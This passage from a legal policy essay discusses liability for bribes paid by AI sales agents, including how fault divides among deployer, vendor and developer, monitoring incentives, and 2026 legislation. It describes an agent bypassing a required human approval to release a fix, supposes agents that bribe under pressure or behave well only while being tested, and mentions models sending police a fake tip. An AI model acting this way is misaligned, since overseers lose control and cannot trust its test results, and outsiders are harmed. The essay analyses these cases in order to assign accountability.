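Some deployers may also invent the excuse. A manager could ask a friendly distributor to hide an instruction to the agent in an invoice, then blame the invoice for the payment. Investigators could rerun the task without the hidden text. If the agent still paid the consultancy nearly every time, the text was not the main cause. If the agent stopped paying, investigators would still need to find out who planted the text.

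### Dividing responsibility among deployer, vendor and developer

A company with a right to audit its distributor can examine the distributor's invoices and bank statements and may find the extra $15 per device that went to a hospital official. An AI model has no equivalent of these accounts. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, which even the people who trained it find very difficult to interpret. The deployer often can't see these numbers, and did not choose the training data. Krook describes the developer as a third person in the relationship between principal and agent, because the developer also sets limits and standing instructions.

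The Singapore discussion paper from IMDA starts from what each party controls. Applied to a sales agent, its approach gives roughly this division:

| Party | What it controls | What it is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training, safety tests and general limits | Which tests the model failed, and what other customers have reported |
| Vendor of the agent product | Instructions, tools and approval steps | How the product works and when its model changed |
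| Deployer | Sales target, permissions and where it uses the agent | Who the consultants and officials are, and what fees are normal |

One incident that the Singapore group discussed shows how hard it can be to assign fault. An AI agent had fixed a bug, but releasing the fix required approval from the head of engineering. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent got around the approval step and released the fix. The developer may have trained the model to be too persistent, the vendor may have made the approval step too easy to bypass, or the company may have given the agent more access than it needed. Each party has evidence that the others would need to prove their case.

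Chains of agents make this harder. Srinivasan (2026) notes that one agent may split a task among specialised agents from different companies, while the liability rules now being written are generally designed for a single agent. The scanner company's agent might ask a second firm's agent to find local advisers and a third firm's agent to pay them. Bribery law has long dealt with consultants who hire other consultants, but those consultants are people who can be identified by name. The scanner company should therefore record which agent took each step and which firm was responsible for it.

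Contracts can settle part of the question in advance. A vendor can give an indemnity, which is a promise to cover losses that its product causes. Vendors with more bargaining power may disclaim responsibility instead, and the Singapore group worried that each party would pass the risk down until the end user bore all of it. An indemnity capped at one year's fees of $60,000 would cover little of a $10 million fine. English courts may also refuse to enforce an indemnity for a criminal fine. In 2010 the Court of Appeal stopped the supermarket chain Safeway from recovering a competition penalty from the directors and employees it blamed. A contract also normally binds only the parties to it, so a rival bidder that lost the tender cannot rely on the indemnity.

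Product liability would let injured people sue the developer or vendor directly. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI agents are similar enough to traditional products that tort law needs only targeted changes. One such change would be to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American producers are liable even if they were careful. In the European Union, new product-liability rules cover defective AI systems that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

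These rules offer little help with bribery. The EU rules compensate individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost data, and a rival bidder that lost a contract has suffered none of these. American tort law also often denies compensation for purely financial losses. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could make an exception when an AI agent acts criminally, which would give the rival bidder a better claim.

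The Singapore group also considered making several parties jointly liable. Suppose a rival bidder proves a loss of $1 million, and a court finds the deployer 50 percent responsible, the vendor 30 percent and the developer 20 percent. The rival could collect the whole amount from the deployer, which would then have to recover $500,000 from the vendor and developer. If the vendor had gone bankrupt, its $300,000 share would fall on the deployer and developer rather than the rival. Some members objected that liability without fault would treat careful companies the same as careless ones, and that users might take less care if others had to pay.

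Joint liability is useful for compensation but doesn't establish who committed a crime, because prosecutors have to prove an offence against each company separately. It makes sense to start with the deployer, which chose the sales target and keeps the profit. The developer of a general-purpose model has probably never heard of the hospital, but its position would be much worse if it had known that the model paid bribes under pressure and had withheld the test results from its customers.

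### Differences that help accountability

In some ways, an AI agent is easier to hold to account than a human intermediary. A deployer can keep a record of every message its agent sends, while a consultant may make a deal over dinner and write nothing down. The agent's task can also be rerun with one fact changed, which can help the deployer as well as the prosecution. Suppose an agent hired a consultancy owned by an official's relative. If it hires the consultancy equally often in reruns where the owner is a stranger, the family connection probably did not influence the choice.

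Corrections to AI agents can also spread much further. When a company dismisses a corrupt consultant, he can work for its competitors. A developer that finds its model paying advisers whom officials recommend can change the model for every customer who uses it through the developer's servers. The developer can't change copies that customers have downloaded, and some deployers stay on an old version because the new one might disrupt their business. Once a correction is available, though, a deployer that refuses it needs a good reason, especially if its agent can still pay people.

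Correcting an AI agent's model can also destroy evidence. A deployer that blames the model for a bribe will need the uncorrected version to prove that the model was at fault, so the developer should keep a copy.

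## Choosing the standard of liability

A lawmaker who wants to hold deployers liable for bribes their AI agents pay has to decide what a prosecutor or claimant must prove. Existing law offers four main models: knowledge, negligence, failure to prevent, and strict or vicarious liability. They differ in which firms they make liable and what they lead firms to do before a bribe is paid.

### Four rules for the same payment

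Suppose the scanner company's AI agent pays $15,000 to the consultancy owned by the hospital director's brother, and a new statute treats the payment as a bribe even though no human intended it.

| Rule | What someone must prove | What the firm is led to do | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, including willful blindness | The prosecutor: somebody at the firm knew of the bribe or thought it highly probable | Keep suspicious facts away from managers | Firms that never look go free |
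| Negligence | The claimant or regulator: the firm took less care than a reasonable firm, and this led to the bribe | Take the precautions a court is likely to check | Courts set the standard too high or too low |
| Failure to prevent | The prosecutor: the bribe. The firm: adequate procedures | Build a compliance programme and document it | Impressive paperwork succeeds, and careful firms with poor records lose |
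| Strict or vicarious liability | The prosecutor or claimant: the agent paid the bribe while working for the firm | Prevent bribes where that costs less than the expected fines, but perhaps avoid finding the rest | Firms that did everything right still pay |

The knowledge rule spares firms that were only careless or unlucky, which is a good reason to keep it for crimes that carry prison sentences. But as companies replace sales staff with software, fewer people will be in a position to know about bribes, so the rule will cover fewer of them.

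Negligence closes that gap, provided courts can say what a reasonable firm would have done. With a new technology they may look to what other firms do, and omitting a cheap test looks reasonable if every deployer omits it. But courts do not have to accept common practice as reasonable. In 1932 an American appeal court held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

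The failure-to-prevent model requires the firm to prove that it took care. This suits AI agents fairly well, because the firm deploying the agent has the logs and test results, which the prosecutor initially lacks.

The table treats vicarious liability as a form of strict liability, as Kraakman does in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998). Under strict liability, a court does not have to judge the firm's precautions, which matters most when the right precautions are hard for a court to specify. Arlen and Kraakman point out in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that a pay plan that rewards good performance is also likely to reward profitable misconduct, and that judges can't easily tell a legitimate plan from a harmful one. An AI agent's sales target raises the same problem. A judge would find it hard to say whether the target should have been 10 percent lower, but a firm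 that is liable for every bribe the agent pays has a reason to work it out.

### Why fines must rise as detection falls

If authorities catch only one bribe in ten, a firm fined only for the harm from that one pays nothing for the other nine. Suppose each bribe does $100,000 of harm to rival bidders and the public. For the average fine per bribe to equal that harm, the fine for a detected bribe has to be $1 million when the chance of detection is 10 percent, and $10 million when it is 1 percent. In general, the fine has to equal the harm divided by the chance of detection.

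Nobody knows what share of foreign bribes authorities detect, so a lawmaker who applied this rule would have to guess. Large fines also fail against firms that cannot pay them. Arlen and Kraakman cite a study of organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990, in which 35.7 percent could not afford even to compensate for the harm they caused. More of them would be unable to pay a fine of ten times the harm.

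### How strict liability can discourage monitoring

A firm can affect both the number of offences and the chance that authorities detect them. Suppose a deployer's AI agents would commit 10 offences a year without monitoring, and authorities would detect 10 percent of them. A monitoring system costs $100,000 a year and cuts the offences to six, but it creates records and alerts that raise the chance of detection to 40 percent.

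| | No monitoring | Monitoring, same fine | Monitoring, reduced fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of detection | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Expected number detected | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Fine for each one detected | $1 million | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Expected fines | $1 million | $2.4 million | $600,000 |
| Cost of monitoring | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total expected cost to the firm | $1 million | $2.5 million | $700,000 |

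With a fixed fine of $1 million, monitoring prevents four offences and costs the firm an extra $1.5 million. A higher fine increases that extra cost. At $10 million per offence, the firm would expect to pay $10 million without monitoring and $24.1 million with it.

Arlen and Kraakman identified this problem in companies with human employees. In their example, monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from five to three but raises the chance of detection from one in five to one in two. Expected fines therefore go up by half, however large the fine is. This can happen even if the firm's records aren't public, because prosecutors can demand them. In one case Arlen and Kraakman describe, the government used the investment firm Princeton Newport's own trading records and taped phone calls as evidence against it. Prosecutors could use an AI agent's logs in the same way.

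The remedy is a lower fine for firms that monitor. The $250,000 in the table is the $100,000 of harm divided by the new 40 percent chance of detection. With that fine, the firm's expected cost equals the cost to society, which is $1 million without monitoring and $700,000 with it ($600,000 of harm plus $100,000 for the system). Monitoring is then cheaper for the firm as well as for society.

A lawmaker could go further and excuse a firm that monitors well, as section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act excuses one with adequate procedures. The firm in the example would then pay only $100,000, and other people would bear the $600,000 of remaining harm. If its agents bring in $500,000 a year before any of these costs, they bring in less than the $700,000 they cost society, and it would be better if the firm did not use them. The firm would still keep them under a complete defence, because it would make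 $400,000, whereas the reduced fine would leave it with a $200,000 loss and a good reason to stop. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour reducing liability over removing it.

Firms also need a reason to report what they find. Suppose a firm discovers an offence that authorities have a 20 percent chance of finding by themselves. Reporting it costs the firm $250,000. If the fine for an unreported offence that authorities find is $1 million, silence costs $200,000 on average, so the firm will say nothing. That fine would have to be more than $1.25 million for reporting to cost less than silence.

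Part of this theory depends on employees' fear of being caught. Arlen and Kraakman note that a firm under strict liability may announce that it records its brokers' calls and then save money by not listening to them. The brokers may guess this and keep breaking the law. An AI agent faces no prison sentence or dismissal, so monitoring reduces its offences only if the firm acts on what it finds, for example by blocking payments or changing the agent's instructions.

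Monitoring could be more effective with AI agents than with people, because a correction can reach every copy of an agent at once. If monitoring cut the 10 offences to two, the firm's expected cost at the full $1 million fine would be $900,000, including $100,000 for the monitoring system. The firm would then choose to monitor even under strict liability, as it would whenever monitoring left fewer than 2.25 offences. Strict liability is therefore more of a problem where logs mainly preserve evidence of past bribes than where monitoring stops most bribes before the money leaves.

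### Whether good procedures should be a defence

American bribery law has no compliance defence. Congress dropped a version of one in 1988, and in 2010 the US Chamber of Commerce, citing the UK's new Bribery Act, asked Congress to add one to the FCPA. Supporters argued that a company with 50,000 employees cannot stop every one of them from paying a bribe, yet it can be convicted under vicarious liability however hard it tried. Prosecutors have discretion to give credit for a good programme, so a company can't tell in advance how much its spending on compliance will help it. A statutory defence would make that more certain.

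Opponents replied that prosecutors and judges already take compliance into account. They feared that a defence would reward paper programmes, meaning policies and training courses that a company buys to show a court and then ignores. Congress did not add the defence, though American law has moved some way towards one in practice. *Organizational Misconduct* traces a shift since the sentencing guidelines of 1991 from strict vicarious liability towards liability that depends on the organisation's care. Courts and agencies typically judge that care by whether the organisation had internal compliance structures "ostensibly designed" to detect and discourage misconduct, a test that a paper programme can pass.

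British experience also gives little support to the promise of certainty, since juries have returned only one known verdict on adequate procedures under section 7.

AI agents change this debate because an outsider can test many of their controls. If a company claims that its system blocks payments to officials' relatives, an expert can feed 1,000 such payments into a copy and count how many get through. Nobody can test a training course this way. Arlen and Kraakman observe that courts assess durable technology, such as cameras and tape recorders, more easily than human effort, and an agent's permissions and logs are closer to durable technology.

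Testing mostly strengthens the case for a defence, because a company could estimate before any bribe occurs how a court would judge its controls. But test reports, like compliance programmes, can look good on paper without preventing bribery. A deployer could choose scenarios that its agent passes, or use an agent that detects tests and behaves well only during them. The defence should therefore depend on tests that an independent expert can repeat with scenarios the deployer has not seen. The statute also should not treat a fixed pass mark as enough, because a firm completely excused by a misconduct rate below 1 in 1,000 would have little reason to reach 1 in 10,000.

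Arlen and Kraakman mention combining a defence with a reduced penalty, so that firms that neglect their duties face a criminal penalty and the rest face civil liability. Under this rule, a company that deployed an AI agent with poor controls would be convicted and pay the full fine. One with good controls that reported the bribe would avoid a conviction but still pay $250,000. This also largely answers the objection to convicting a company when no human did anything wrong. For bribery through AI agents, the combination seems better than any of the four rules alone, though it needs a court or regulator that can judge controls competently.

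### Proposals for AI agents

Most writing on AI liability concerns compensation for accidents, not bribery, but the choice of standard is much the same. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, argues for vicarious liability, under which the deployer would answer for wrongful harm that the machine does in the course of its deployment, as an employer answers for an employee. The reason is that machines that learn can cause harm that no designer or user could foresee, so a victim who has to prove negligence may get nothing. Huberman also rejects the strict liability that the law imposes for explosives and wild animals, because those are unusually dangerous, whereas a self-driving car may be safer than the human driver it replaces.

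In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier reaches a similar view by looking at firms' incentives. He argues that if companies could blame faulty AI for mistakes, they would replace writers, lawyers and doctors with software partly to escape responsibility. He accepts that liability could make many current uses of AI agents unprofitable. One of his examples is Google's AI search summaries, for which a German court held the company liable in June 2026. Tests had found errors in about 10 percent of the summaries. He thinks users would benefit if liability forced Google to make such errors very rare.

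Negligence appeals to people who want careful firms to be safe from liability. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises the main difficulty with this standard. If reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders, he writes, companies have to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework. Under negligence, a firm that took every sensible precaution would owe victims nothing, even if its agent still caused harm once in 10,000 transactions.

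The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, wants strict liability for developers whose most powerful systems cause catastrophic harm. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. It also warns that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which can do little to test or repair the model.

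A lawmaker could combine strict liability with compulsory insurance, so that victims get paid even if the firm is bankrupt. Suppose a deployer's agent handles 20,000 transactions a year and causes a loss in 1 of every 10,000, with an average loss of $50,000. An insurer would have to charge $100,000 a year plus its own costs. If the agent caused a loss in only 1 of every 100,000 transactions, the insurer could charge $10,000 plus costs. The firm would then have a reason to choose the safer agent without a court deciding what care was reasonable. This works less well for bribery, because many legal systems restrict insurance against criminal fines, and a policy that paid the fines would remove much of their deterrent effect. Insurance is more useful for compensating a rival bidder harmed by the bribe.

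Heavy liability could also deter useful deployment. When Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protection for developers in 2025, her office said that "outdated liability rules discourage innovation" and expose developers to unlimited legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools, according to NBC News. The proposal would not have protected developers who acted recklessly. A similar concern applies to companies that deploy AI agents. If an agent pays fewer bribes than the sales staff it would replace, holding companies to a stricter standard for agents than for staff could increase bribery by leading them to keep the staff. Applying the same standard to agents and staff avoids this problem.

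Monitoring is harder for small firms to justify partly because some costs do not shrink with the business. Suppose a firm a tenth the size of the one in the earlier example expects one offence a year, with a 10 percent chance of detection. Its expected fine without monitoring is $100,000. If the monitoring system still costs $100,000, the firm would pay $160,000 in total even with the reduced fine, so it would not monitor. Monitoring would not benefit society overall either, because the system would prevent only $40,000 of harm. If ten such firms shared a system for $10,000 each, each firm's total would fall to $70,000 and monitoring would be worthwhile. A good rule for small deployers would therefore encourage shared monitoring rather than require each firm to copy a bank's compliance department.

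### Lawmaking in late 2026

The Trump administration wants to rely more on lawsuits than on new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Later that month, AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call. On 9 October, the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing.

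Lawsuits work only if somebody has a claim. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an AI agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted. Relying on lawsuits is particularly difficult for bribery because American courts do not let private parties sue under the FCPA, so a rival bidder would need another basis for its claim.

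Several proposals in Congress would create new liability, mostly for developers. The hacking bill that Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. As Stanciuc describes it, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which is strict liability.

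The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, takes a product-liability approach. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn, broken warranties and strict liability. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified or intentionally misused a system, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. A deployer could ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and solvent. This rule may be sensible when a defective product injures someone, but it would also let a deployer that profited from a bribe leave the case.

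Other senators are considering a duty of care, which resembles negligence. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a separate Senate draft that combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, and would also displace state regulation. Depending on its final wording, such a law could remove California's bar on blaming an AI system for acting autonomously.

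Some of these plans would have little effect on ordinary deployers. McGuireWoods notes that the requirements in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft from June 2026, are mainly for developers of the most advanced models and would not apply to most companies that use AI in their daily work. None of the proposals targets bribery, and most would probably not cover a payment by the scanner company's agent.

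The politics may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. They are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could veto the bills.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have kept fault as the basis for claims but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, could have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

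The EU's new product-liability rules, which cover products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, partly serve the same purpose. They treat software as a product, and a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. This partly addresses the Future of Life Institute's concern about evidence that only developers can see. However, the rules apply mainly to manufacturers, and to a deployer chiefly if it substantially modifies the agent. National law still governs claims that a deployer carelessly used an agent that had no defect, so the standard of proof may differ between Germany and Spain.
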